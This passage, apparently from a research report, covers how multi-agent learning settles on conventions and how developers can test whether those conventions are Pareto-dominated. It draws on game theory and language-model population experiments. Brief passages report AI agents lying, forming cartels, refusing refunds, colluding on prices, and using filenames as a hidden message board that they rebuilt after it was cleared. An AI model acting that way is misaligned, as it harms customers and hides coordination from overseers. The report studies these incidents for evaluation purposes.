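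Wang and Wu list other designed rules that optimise different things. Variants of log-linear learning, a form of logit choice, maximise a game's potential, a function that rises whenever an agent improves its own payoff. In the stag hunt, hare has the higher potential, so these rules select the dominated convention. Another family makes agents "content" or "discontent" according to their payoffs and selects the joint action with the highest total payoff, even if that action is not an equilibrium. A developer therefore has to check what a rule optimises before relying on it.

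The same rule that helps players in a stag hunt can also lead sellers to collude. Wang and Wu apply it to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and can remember only a limited number of noisy market signals. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe the market accurately, every stochastically stable outcome is collusive under suitable settings. Even the least profitable firm then earns more than the lowest profit any firm would make under ordinary competition. Identical firms can get arbitrarily close to sharing a monopoly's profit. A longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's expected payoff and may raise it.

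Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-round equilibrium, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they share the monopoly output of 6, the price is 6 and each earns 18. The firms gain 4 between them, while buyers' surplus falls from 32 to 18.

These results cover finite games in which each agent's beliefs come from a finite list. If an agent rounds the probability that its partner will choose one of two actions to the nearest 10 per cent, it has 11 possible beliefs for each state of the environment. With 100 states, it has 11¹⁰⁰ possible beliefs, and drawing a useful new one at random would take impractically long. A developer could still make a deep-learning agent explore less as its reward rises, but the proof would no longer guarantee which convention the agent reached.

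### Steering policy gradients

Shcherbinin and colleagues work with policy gradient algorithms, which many developers use. The developer chooses which equilibria she wants, for example by payoff dominance. The basin-entry probability is the chance that, within a set number of updates, training reaches a region from which ordinary policy gradient is sure to converge to one of these equilibria. This measure is useful because it separates reaching the right basin from converging once there.

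The extra term that enlarged stag's basin in their experiments has two parts. One accounts for how an agent's present policy affects its own later learning, and the other for how it affects its partner's. The researchers tested each part from 100 starting points in the stag hunt and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma:

| Learning rule | Stag hunt: runs that cooperated | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: runs that cooperated |
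|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With the agent's own later learning | 27% | 8% |
| With the partner's later learning | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

All the improvement in the stag hunt came from taking the partner's learning into account. Of the 441 starting points on the full grid, the combined rule switched 72 from hare to stag and none from stag to hare. Giving more weight to the term for the partner's learning raised the share of starting points that led to stag from 30 to 63 per cent.

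The theory guarantees a larger basin only if the extra term pushes agents towards the chosen equilibrium when they are near it. In the stag hunt, the researchers could check the first update from every starting point, and it mostly pointed towards stag. Nobody can check every starting point for a network with thousands of parameters.

They also tried the method on neural networks in five environments, running each method 25 times in each. The methods differed in only one, a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a counter separates two cooks and neither can make soup alone. The median final score there was zero for every method. Accounting for the partner's learning gave the highest mean, 4.8, but almost all of that came from a single run that scored 117. Ordinary learning had a mean of 3.1, and four of its runs scored at least 3.

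The mean scores are therefore weak evidence of which method enters the cooperative basin more often. Four successes in 25 runs are compatible with a basin-entry probability of about 6 to 35 per cent, and one success with a probability of about 1 to 20 per cent. To tell the methods apart, a developer would have to train many more runs and count the successful ones.

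## Perturbation tests: disturbing a settled population

Once a population has settled on a convention, a developer can test that convention by disturbing the population. She can make the agents act more randomly for a while, or replace some of them with agents that always follow another convention, and then watch how the population responds. It may return to its old convention, move to a new one, or fail to settle.

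If the agents follow a different convention after a tester removes the disturbance, the game has at least two stable states. By increasing the disturbance in steps, she can also measure how firmly the population holds its present convention. Neither result shows whether one convention is better than another, so she also has to compare each agent's earnings before the disturbance with its earnings once the population has settled again.

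### Raising exploration and lowering it again

Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, studied a population that chooses between a wasteful technology, W, and an efficient one, S. Each is worth more to its users the more people use it, but users of W also pay a cost γ, which lies between 0 and 1. If a share *x* of the population uses W, the payoffs on a suitable scale are:

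payoff of W = *x* − γ

payoff of S = 1 − *x*

Each agent earns 1 − γ if they all use W and 1 if they all use S, so W is Pareto-dominated. Both are conventions, because a lone user of S earns nothing and a lone user of W loses γ.

The agents learn by Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate, Q, of what each technology pays, and after every round it moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest payoff. It then chooses W with probability:

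e^(Q_W/*T*) / (e^(Q_W/*T*) + e^(Q_S/*T*))

The number *T* is called the temperature. When it is close to zero, an agent nearly always picks the technology with the higher estimate. When it is very high, the agent picks almost at random.

Once the population has settled, the estimates match the actual payoffs, and the share using W satisfies:

*T* ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = 2*x* − 1 − γ

The right-hand side is W's payoff advantage. A share that solves this equation is a logit equilibrium, in which agents favour the better action but still sometimes choose the other. At low temperatures the equation has three solutions. The highest and lowest are stable, and the middle one is a tipping share. The population moves to the highest solution if more agents than this use W, and to the lowest if fewer do.

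In an exploration sweep, the developer raises the temperature slowly from zero and then lowers it again. In an example that Leonardos and colleagues give, the share using W has fallen to 69 per cent when the temperature reaches a critical value. With a slight further increase, it drops to 15 per cent. A cost of γ = 0.04 reproduces these figures, and the equation then gives the rest of the sweep:

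| Temperature | Share using W as temperature rises | Tipping share | Share using W as temperature falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 55% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 61% | 12% |
| 0.425 | 69% | 69% | 15% |
| 0.45 | 18% | None | 18% |

As the temperature rises, more agents try S by chance, which makes W less attractive to the others. The share using W falls while the tipping share rises, until they meet at 69 per cent. Above the temperature where they meet, no equilibrium has a majority using W. When the temperature falls again, the share using W is already below the tipping share, so the population ends with everyone using S. The first and last rows therefore have the same temperature but different outcomes, a dependence on history called hysteresis.

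Each agent earns 0.96 before the sweep and 1 after it, but at a temperature of 0.45 the average is only about 0.7, because so many agents choose different technologies. A developer who compared payoffs mid-sweep would think she had made things worse.

Halving every payoff has the same effect as doubling the temperature. Leonardos and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could run the sweep by temporarily taxing both technologies. The tax favours neither technology, whereas the altered rewards in the search method described earlier can make one action more attractive than another. In the units used here, the critical temperature is always below 0.5, and it falls as γ rises, so a more wasteful technology takes less exploration to dislodge.

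### The same sweep in a stag hunt

This method works so well in the technology game because the efficient option, S, is also risk-dominant. In an evenly split population, S earns γ more than W. S also earns more when everyone uses it than W does when everyone uses W, and its worst payoff is 0, compared with −γ for W. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore call S "super-dominant".

Stag has the higher payoff but the worse worst case. If a share *p* of the population hunts stag, the equation becomes:

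*T* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 3*p* − 2

Suppose everyone hunts stag and the developer begins a temperature sweep. At a temperature of 0.3, 94 per cent still hunt stag. The share falls to 88 per cent at the critical temperature, about 0.32, and to 0.2 per cent just above it. When she lowers the temperature again, everyone ends up hunting hare and earns 2 instead of 4, so the test itself has destroyed the better convention.

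If she starts with hare hunters instead, the population returns to hare, and she may wrongly conclude that no better convention exists.

A higher temperature doesn't help. At very high temperatures, slightly fewer than half the agents hunt stag. To get back to the stag equilibrium as the temperature falls, the share hunting stag would have to pass through the range between 1/2 and 2/3. No logit equilibrium lies in that range, because hare earns more there and agents choose the lower-earning action less than half the time. The population therefore stays below one half and moves towards hare as exploration decreases.

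Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, proved that this gap exists in every symmetric two-by-two coordination game whose tipping share isn't one half. They also simulated a pair of Q-learners in a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a shared hare 1.5. The pair began close to the stag equilibrium, went through a period of high exploration and ended at the hare equilibrium. A sweep can have this effect even if only one agent explores more.

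They also proved that the gain or loss from a sweep can be arbitrarily large. A developer can add 996 to whatever an agent earns when its partner hunts stag without changing how the agents learn, just as she could subtract 3 in the earlier example. But the sweep then lowers each agent's payoff from 1,000 to 2.

When two agents prefer different conventions, as in the restaurant game, the result can depend on when and how much each explores. In a larger game with ten actions per agent, Leonardos and Piliouras started learning near each of the 100 combinations of actions. The runs settled in different places before the sweep, but afterwards they all settled in the same one, which had the highest potential. But the stag hunt shows that the equilibrium with the highest potential may be dominated.

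Teams with a shared reward can also lose a good convention during a sweep. In the climbing game, agents that start from random play settle on the reward of 7, so a team that had found the reward of 11 would lose it if the sweep made its play nearly random.

Some populations would abandon stag without a sweep. In *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, Osawa (2026) studied agents that observe only a few others before they choose. If each agent sees two others, a two-action coordination game has only one logit equilibrium at any temperature above zero, and that equilibrium approaches the risk-dominant convention as the temperature falls. In the stag hunt, such an agent hunts stag only if both agents it saw did. If 99 per cent of the population hunts stag, about 98 per cent of agents see two stag hunters, so the share falls to 98 per cent, then to 96, and eventually to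 almost nothing.

A developer can still use a sweep if she saves the original policies first. With neural networks, she should also check that the agents haven't forgotten how to do the task after a long period of nearly random play. If each agent now does worse even with one of its old partners, it may have lost skill, although a clash of conventions would look similar. Training the agents for longer at low exploration would help her tell the two apart.

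### Committed minorities

Unlike an exploration sweep, a committed-minority test requires the developer to know of another convention. She makes some agents always follow that alternative and increases their share until the others switch. The smallest share that makes them switch is the critical mass.

For agents that make best replies in a large stag hunt, the critical mass equals the share of mistakes needed to leave each convention. It is twice as large for hare as for stag, so hare, the worse convention, is more robust by this measure.

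Payoffs during the test can again be misleading. If 20 per cent of a hare-hunting population is committed to stag, the hare hunters average 2.2 instead of 2, because they sometimes meet a partner who is hunting stag. The committed agents average only 0.8. The population as a whole averages 1.92, slightly less than before, even though everyone would get 4 if they all hunted stag. The developer should compare payoffs only when the committed agents are gone or everyone has switched to stag.

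If agents remember only a few encounters, the critical mass can be much smaller than the payoffs suggest. Suppose a large population uses one of two equally good words. If every agent could see what all the others were doing, half the population would have to be committed to the new word before anyone else had a reason to adopt it. Now suppose that each ordinary agent instead uses whichever word it heard from most of its last five partners. If a share *f* is committed, the total share *q* using the new word settles where:

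*q* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × (probability that at least three of five partners use the new word)

Each partner uses the new word with probability *q*. When 10 per cent of agents are committed to the new word, it spreads to only 11 per cent of the population. With 16 per cent, it reaches 23 per cent and stops. With 17 per cent, it doesn't stop until everyone has adopted it. Some agents happen to meet several committed partners in a row and switch, which makes others more likely to switch.

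According to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, human groups in a laboratory experiment switched conventions when the committed minority reached 25 per cent, while theoretical models give thresholds between 10 and 40 per cent. For most of the four language models the paper tested, the critical mass was smaller when agents met only their neighbours than when any agent could meet any other. In the most uneven network, the median critical mass ranged from 3 to 35 per cent, depending on which agents were committed. A developer who tests agents in random pairs may therefore overestimate how stable they will be after release.

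The length of the test matters too. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple agents that adopt the behaviour they have seen most often around them, while committed agents move from place to place. In most settings, the committed agents converted everyone if the simulation ran long enough. A critical mass measured in such a system is the share of committed agents needed to convert the population within a given time, so a developer should report that time with the result.

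She also has to let the ordinary agents adapt as they would after release. If she freezes policies that don't respond to past encounters, no minority can change them, but agents that keep learning might quickly abandon the convention.

### Language models choosing between letters

Language-model agents can adapt without further training if their prompts include a record of past encounters. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used this ability to study how conventions form and change. Most of the populations had 24 agents, all copies of one language model. In each interaction, two random agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt showed its last five interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a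 larger population.

Populations of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all came to agree on a single letter, and all except Llama 2 did so within about 15 rounds. Agreement also emerged in populations of 200 agents and with a list of all 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others. When agents running on Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction, they picked it 56.3 per cent of the time. The increase came from how they responded to their earlier interactions. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. When the letters in that history were swapped, an agent chose Q next in only 45 per cent of cases. Such asymmetries build up as agents interact,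 so a developer can't rule out a collective preference by testing one agent at a time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations with full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. For most models, the other agents had 30 rounds to switch. The critical mass depended on both the model and the letter, and ranged from 2 per cent in one Llama 3 population (one agent out of 48) to 67 per cent in a Llama 2 population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even when no agents were committed to the other. When the committed group was too small, the population ended in a mixed state, because the committed agents never changed their letter.

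Every letter in these experiments carried the same reward, so a population that a single agent could overturn earned as much as one that could withstand a majority. The differences in critical mass therefore had nothing to do with how good the conventions were.

### Whether the agents repeat their training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that these agents might not be forming conventions spontaneously. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about coordination games, so they could be reproducing outcomes learned from that text.

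To test this, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 language models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled anything in social science, what a player should do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer models, though still many, correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg noted that people can have the same advantage, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in such games.

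They also objected that the simulation made agreement easier by having an agent keep only the matching word after a success. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is a standard part of the game. The rule helps two agents agree, but different pairs can agree on different words, and if all agents stuck to the word from their first success, the population might never agree.

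On the role of training data, the *Reply* pointed out that the models misunderstood their situation. When the researchers asked several models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, they always said one opponent. Knowing how to coordinate with one partner doesn't explain how a population comes to agree. The *Reply* also argued that if the agents had been reciting the advice to repeat a successful choice, they would not have given way to a committed minority, and the Llama 3.1 agents would not have abandoned a letter that had always worked.

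The argument about minorities is weaker than the one about Llama 3.1. An agent that had read about coordination games would also know to try to match its partners, so it might well change its letter after repeated failures. The Llama 3.1 agents had no failures in memory when they began to switch, so the advice to repeat a success can't explain their behaviour. Their preference for one letter may still come from training data in some other way.

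*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* provides some evidence from outside the dispute. In its version of the game, every agent at first saw the ten names in the same order, and populations agreed very quickly. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth succeeded in two runs out of three. The paper concludes that the models agree largely because they already favour the same names, though they do negotiate when that cue is weaker. (Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so a shared order can't explain their results.)

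Nine of its twelve models formed conventions and were tested with committed minorities of 10 to 40 per cent. The smallest minority that overturned a convention in at least half the runs was 20 per cent for two models, 30 per cent for two and 40 per cent for three. The other two models never switched.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. One model formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, but in none when the same description appeared as a table. Another formed a convention only when its prompt described the agent as self-interested.

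A developer may not need to know whether her agents are negotiating or relying on what they have read, as long as they behave the same way after release. But an agent that recognises a textbook game may not recognise the same incentives in a shipping schedule or an exchange of software messages. She should therefore run these tests on the actual task, with the prompts and models she plans to release.

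### Stability and quality

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows how far stability can vary between conventions of equal value. In its experiment, language-model agents again coordinated on a word, with the same payoff for every word. For one pair of words in a DeepSeek population, a committed group of 3 per cent was enough to replace the first word with the second, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. The stronger word in a pair, and the size of its advantage, also varied with the language model.

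A developer who treated critical mass as a measure of quality would rate the second word more than 20 times as highly as the first, although both have the same payoff. Flint and colleagues point out that many real alternatives differ in welfare. In those cases the more stable convention could be better or worse, and the developer has to measure payoffs to find out which.

At the end of either kind of test, the evaluator can check whether the old convention was Pareto-dominated. She removes the disturbance, waits for the population to settle, and compares each agent's payoff with what it earned before, under the same conditions. If the population has settled on a new convention in which no agent earns less and at least one earns more, she can test that convention for profitable deviations. If a thorough search finds none, she has found a convention that Pareto-dominates the old one.

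If the population returns to its old convention, she has only one set of payoffs and nothing to compare it with. Stable conventions therefore look the same in a perturbation test whether they are good or bad:

| | Good convention | Pareto-dominated convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The population returns, as users of the efficient technology do after a sweep. The developer needs a tight upper bound or a complete search to show that the convention is good. | The population returns, as hare hunters do after a sweep. The developer needs another method to find the better convention. |
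| **Fragile** | The population moves and payoffs fall, as when a sweep turns stag hunters into hare hunters. The developer should restore the saved policies and look for ways to protect them. | The population moves and payoffs rise, as when a sweep ends the use of the wasteful technology. If the new convention is stable and no agent loses, the developer has a witness. |

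## How far a diagnosis can be trusted before deployment

Audits, searches and perturbation tests all produce evidence about agents in a test, but a developer wants to know how they will do after release. To conclude that she can reliably tell a bad convention from a task limit, she has to rely on five premises:

1. The test game has the payoffs of the deployed one.
2. The benchmark is attainable.
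3. The search for a better convention was wide enough.
4. The test population resembles the deployed one.
5. The convention seen in testing will persist.

If each of the five premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 per cent. But she rarely needs all of them. The benchmark and the search matter most when she has neither a witness nor a score close to an upper bound, because either would make up for a poor benchmark and a narrow search. The other three premises matter for every verdict.

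### Payoffs in the test and after release

A failed attempt to cooperate might lose a simulated agent one point, but after release it also keeps a customer waiting, which the simulated payoff may omit. The developer can work out how large such an error would have to be to change her diagnosis. If every payoff in her stag hunt is within *e* of the true one, differences between payoffs can be off by up to 2*e*, as in a simulated payoff table. Stag is then sure to remain better than hare, where its advantage is 2, if *e* is below 1. But a hunter who switches to hare alone loses only 1, and that is sure to remain a loss only if *e* is below 0.5. She should therefore estimate most carefully what an agent could earn by deviating alone from the better convention.

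Language models raise a harder problem, because their behaviour can depend on things unrelated to payoffs. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, one model cooperated 58 percentage points less often when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order. Twelve models were also given a bargaining test, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejecting normally gives the responder nothing, but in one version it gave 40 points, so the responder should have refused any lower offer. Only one model correctly adjusted its threshold, the lowest offer it would accept. Two adjusted theirs too little, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and more capable models may respond better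 to incentives.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that toy games cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The games are too simple, models have probably been trained on text about them, and a model that recognises a test may act differently. Some models may also be so poor at pursuing goals that their cooperation means little. *Agents of Chaos* similarly criticises existing safety benchmarks as too constrained and hard to map to real deployments.

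Testing on the real task resolves much of the doubt about a diagnosis. A developer can also change the payoffs and see whether the agents respond. If they keep to a convention after she has made it unprofitable, they are following a habit, and an analysis of their incentives won't predict what they do. The Foundation recommends measuring separate properties of agents across many tasks, including whether an agent looks for changes that would benefit everyone. Simulated games would then test predictions based on those properties. The Foundation concedes that the predictions could fail if the list of properties omits an important one or defines one badly.

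### Benchmarks and searches

A benchmark is too high if it assumes information the agents lack, as with the controller that could read both warehouse robots' sensors. The developer can avoid blaming the convention for the resulting gap by requiring a witness, which is attainable because her agents have already carried it out. She only has to check that they did so without help they will lack after release.

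A benchmark can also be too low, because the task limit depends on what agents can tell one another, and they may find channels that nobody meant to give them. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI agents attacking another company's systems used filenames as a hidden message board. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that pricing agents with no direct means of communication still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The bound for a single controller with all the agents' observations would still hold, because a hidden channel can't carry information that none of the agents has. If the developer's agents score above the limit calculated for agents that can't communicate, they may be using a channel she didn't know about.

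No search can cover every possible policy, and restarts may reach fewer distinct policies with language models than with randomly initialised networks. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance". When 30 of them began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". With language models, a developer should therefore vary the prompts, the order of the options and the rewards as well as the seed.

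An evaluator can test her search method by building a version of the task with a known better convention and counting how often the search finds it. If it succeeds in only 2 of 20 attempts, then finding nothing on the real task is very weak evidence that no better convention exists. The evidence would be stronger if it succeeded in 19 of 20, although a better convention in the real task could still be harder to find than the one she planted.

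### One different partner in a group of six

Developers often test copies of one model together, but deployed agents will meet other models. Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of a single newcomer in the collective-risk game, where six players must pay 120 units into a pool over ten rounds to avoid a possible disaster. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed the target in 60 games at risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. With so few games, the true success rate could be about 20 to 56 per cent, but it is clearly lower than that of the all-Gemini groups.

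The Gemini agents almost always paid exactly 2 units a round. If all six players do this, the pool reaches exactly 120, so one missed payment makes the group fail. When the pool was 12 units short before the last round, which is 2 units per player, Qwen paid nothing in 92 per cent of cases and Gemini in 0.1 per cent. The researchers also recalculated the 323 failed games in which Qwen had played alongside another model, and found that 92 per cent would have succeeded if every Qwen agent had paid 2 units in the last round and nobody else had acted differently.

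Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 coped with the same partner because they paid more than they needed to. Grok's overpayment had looked like pure waste when it played with copies of itself, but a single Grok agent helped five Qwen agents reach the target in most games. Overpayment also changed how much other agents paid. GPT-5.6 Luna normally paid about 20 units but paid only 10.5 with five Grok partners.

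A developer can test mixed groups, though the number of possible mixtures grows quickly. Five models can fill six seats in 210 combinations, even ignoring seat order. Huynh and colleagues tested the five uniform groups and 50 mixtures of two models. A developer who knows which agents her own will meet can concentrate on those mixtures, but she can't test it with partners that nobody has built yet.

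### Which model a population copies

The mix of agents may also change after release, as users copy whichever agents earn most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the average payoffs from their games. In each step, one agent compares its earnings with those of another agent and is more likely to copy the other's model the more that agent earns. New models arrive rarely, so each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives. The researchers calculated which model would be most common in the long run:

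| Risk of disaster | Population of 6 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B |
| 0.5 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| 0.9 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

In a population of six, all the members play in the same game and face the same risk, so whoever pays least always has the highest expected payoff. Copying therefore favours Qwen even when the group fails because Qwen didn't pay. At a risk of 0.9, groups of the models that selection favoured reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models picked at random.

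A simplified calculation shows why a larger population gives a different result. Suppose one Qwen agent joins a population of Gemini agents at a risk of 0.9. It pays 18 units, and any group that includes it misses the target. The Qwen agent then has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 22 units, while its five partners have the same chance of keeping 20. Gemini agents in other groups keep 20 for certain. If random draws decide who plays together, the expected payoffs are:

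| Population | Qwen agent | Average Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 16.9 |

With 30 agents, most Gemini agents avoid the newcomer, and their success makes Gemini the model to copy. In this calculation, even one extra agent reverses the ranking, but in the full simulation it reversed at seven or eight agents.

The winners stayed the same when the researchers resampled their data or made agents copy high earners more reliably. But the results changed when agents paid little attention to earnings, or when the researchers removed one of the five models. A developer therefore can't assume the same one would win after a competitor releases a new model.

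Which agents can meet can also affect which convention wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated agents based on four language models chose between two words. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The other two both used GPT-4o. In one, "tall" won at least 99.5 per cent of runs when any agent could meet any other, but "short" won at least 94.5 per cent when each agent had only four neighbours. A test that let any agent meet any other would usually have predicted the right convention for other networks, but for that word pair it would almost certainly have predicted the wrong one for agents with four neighbours.

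Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more in behavior than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, identical agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. A more varied population might not have defected all at once, so testing identical agents can exaggerate a problem as well as hide one.

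### Why a convention lasts

Two populations can behave the same way for different reasons, and a change that leaves one convention intact may destroy the other. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tested this with twelve language-model agents that played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent had 10 units and chose how many to contribute. The group's contributions grew by 60 per cent, and the four members then shared them equally. An agent got back only 0.4 of each unit it contributed, so an agent maximising only that round's payoff would contribute nothing.

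After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what contribution was acceptable. Agents could also discuss their plans before contributing and rate one another afterwards, and the ratings affected who played with whom. The researchers removed these features in different combinations to see what each one did.

Asking about expectations raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model. The answers appeared in the agents' later prompts, so the measurement changed their behavior. Discussion mainly brought agents into agreement. By the last three rounds, their estimates of a typical contribution had a standard deviation of about 0.1 with discussion and 0.3 without. The ratings identified low contributors but raised their contributions much less than discussion did.

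Muralidharan and colleagues also replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose idea of an acceptable contribution was half the prevailing one. When they did this after 20 rounds, the difference between the newcomers and the rest almost disappeared within five rounds, but when they did it after only ten, some of the difference remained. Populations that could hold discussions recovered best. This was an easier test than a committed minority would pose, because the newcomers were free to adapt, and the four models were small or fairly old. The results still give developers a reason to test their agents with features such as discussion removed one at a time before release. If the agents rely on discussion to maintain a convention, it may not survive in a product where they can't talk.

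A new version of a model can also end a pattern of behaviour. Anderson describes Claude agents that lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left the responsible training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Other patterns are hard to remove. OpenAI unknowingly cleared its agents' hidden message board, and the agents eventually set it up again.

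The developer needs a convention to last only until she next tests it. She can repeat the diagnosis whenever she changes the model, the prompts or the means of communication, and record each agent's payoffs between diagnoses. This works less well if other companies' agents can change without her knowledge.

### A diagnosis from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. Two scheduling agents share a machine, and each earns a point for every job it finishes on time. After training, they keep to a fixed rota and each earn 60 points a day, with a standard error of 1. The developer freezes one agent's policy and retrains the other against it. The best alternative the retrained agent finds earns it 55 points a day, so neither agent appears to have a reason to abandon the rota unilaterally.

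She then calculates an upper bound. A single controller that could see both queues would finish at most 160 jobs a day, or 80 for each agent. The agents are 20 points short of this, which could be because of their convention or because neither can see the other's queue.

Next, she trains 40 more pairs from new starting points. All of them end up with the same rota, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 7 per cent of such starts lead to a better convention.

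Finally, she tries altered rewards. In one run without the usual penalty for clashes, the agents learn to send messages offering each other the slots they don't need. She then tests this policy under the original rewards on a fresh set of days. Each agent earns 70, again with a standard error of 1. The gain of 10 is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

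To check stability, she again freezes one agent and retrains the other, from ten starting points and for as long as the original training took. The best deviation earns 64, which is less than 70. Lending slots is therefore a witness that the rota is dominated. It may not be the best convention, because the bound is 10 points higher.

With other results, she would have reached a different verdict:

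| Score under the rota | Upper bound for each agent | Best stable alternative found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 70 | Dominated |
| 60 | 61 | None | At the limit |
| 60 | 80 | None | Undetermined |

With a bound of 61, the two agents could gain at most 2 points between them, so searching further would hardly be worthwhile. With a bound of 80 and no witness, she can't tell whether the convention or the task is limiting their scores. The same would be true if the lending policy had earned 70 but an agent could have earned 75 by deviating, since the agents would probably not have kept to the policy.

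Now suppose that some messages get lost. Each percentage point of lost messages costs each agent 1 point a day if they lend slots, and nothing if they follow the rota. The test lost 5 per cent of messages, which is why lending earned 70 instead of 75. At a loss rate of 15 per cent, the two conventions would earn the same. If these are the only two conventions, the diagnosis can go wrong in both directions:

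| Messages lost in the test | Messages lost after release | Lending earns in the test | Lending earns after release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 70 | 70 | Correct: the rota is dominated |
| 5% | 20% | 70 | 55 | False alarm: the rota is better after release |
| 20% | 5% | 55 | 70 | Miss: she rejects the better convention |

In the false alarm, she replaces the rota and each agent loses 5 points a day. In the miss, her verdict is "undetermined", and if she treats that as approval, each agent earns 10 points less than it could. More restarts wouldn't correct either mistake. She can guard against both by measuring the two conventions at several loss rates and then finding out the real network's loss rate. The measurements would show her that the answer changes at 15 per cent.

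### What developers and institutes test

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the tests they ran on it. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. The only multi-agent evaluations he found in system cards were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests of Claude Opus 5.

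Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes those capability tests. Teams of copies of the model searched for hard-to-find facts on the web or rebuilt a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic measured their scores, speed, token use and cost. In the search task, a team of ten scored 93.6 per cent, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. This comparison can show whether a team is worth paying for, but not whether the same agents could have worked together better. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, also has a multi-agent section on rebuilding programs. Neither card lists a test for dominated conventions.

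In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. An earlier report in the same series, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), covers agents within one organisation and recommends testing them in stages, with simulations and deliberate attempts to make them fail. The risk assessment chapter of Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has headings for system evaluations and loss of control but none for groups of agents.

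The Cooperative AI Foundation also asks for better evaluation methods in its *New Memo*, which draws on a workshop with the Brookings Institution. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde presents a more practical contribution, CoopEval, as a way to compare mechanisms that help agents cooperate in social dilemmas. CoopEval tests whether changing the game improves the outcome, but a developer who suspects a dominated convention wants to know whether the agents could do better in the game they already have.

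None of these developers, institutes or research groups reports testing a population of agents for Pareto-dominated conventions before release. Anderson's count doesn't cover models released after August 2026.

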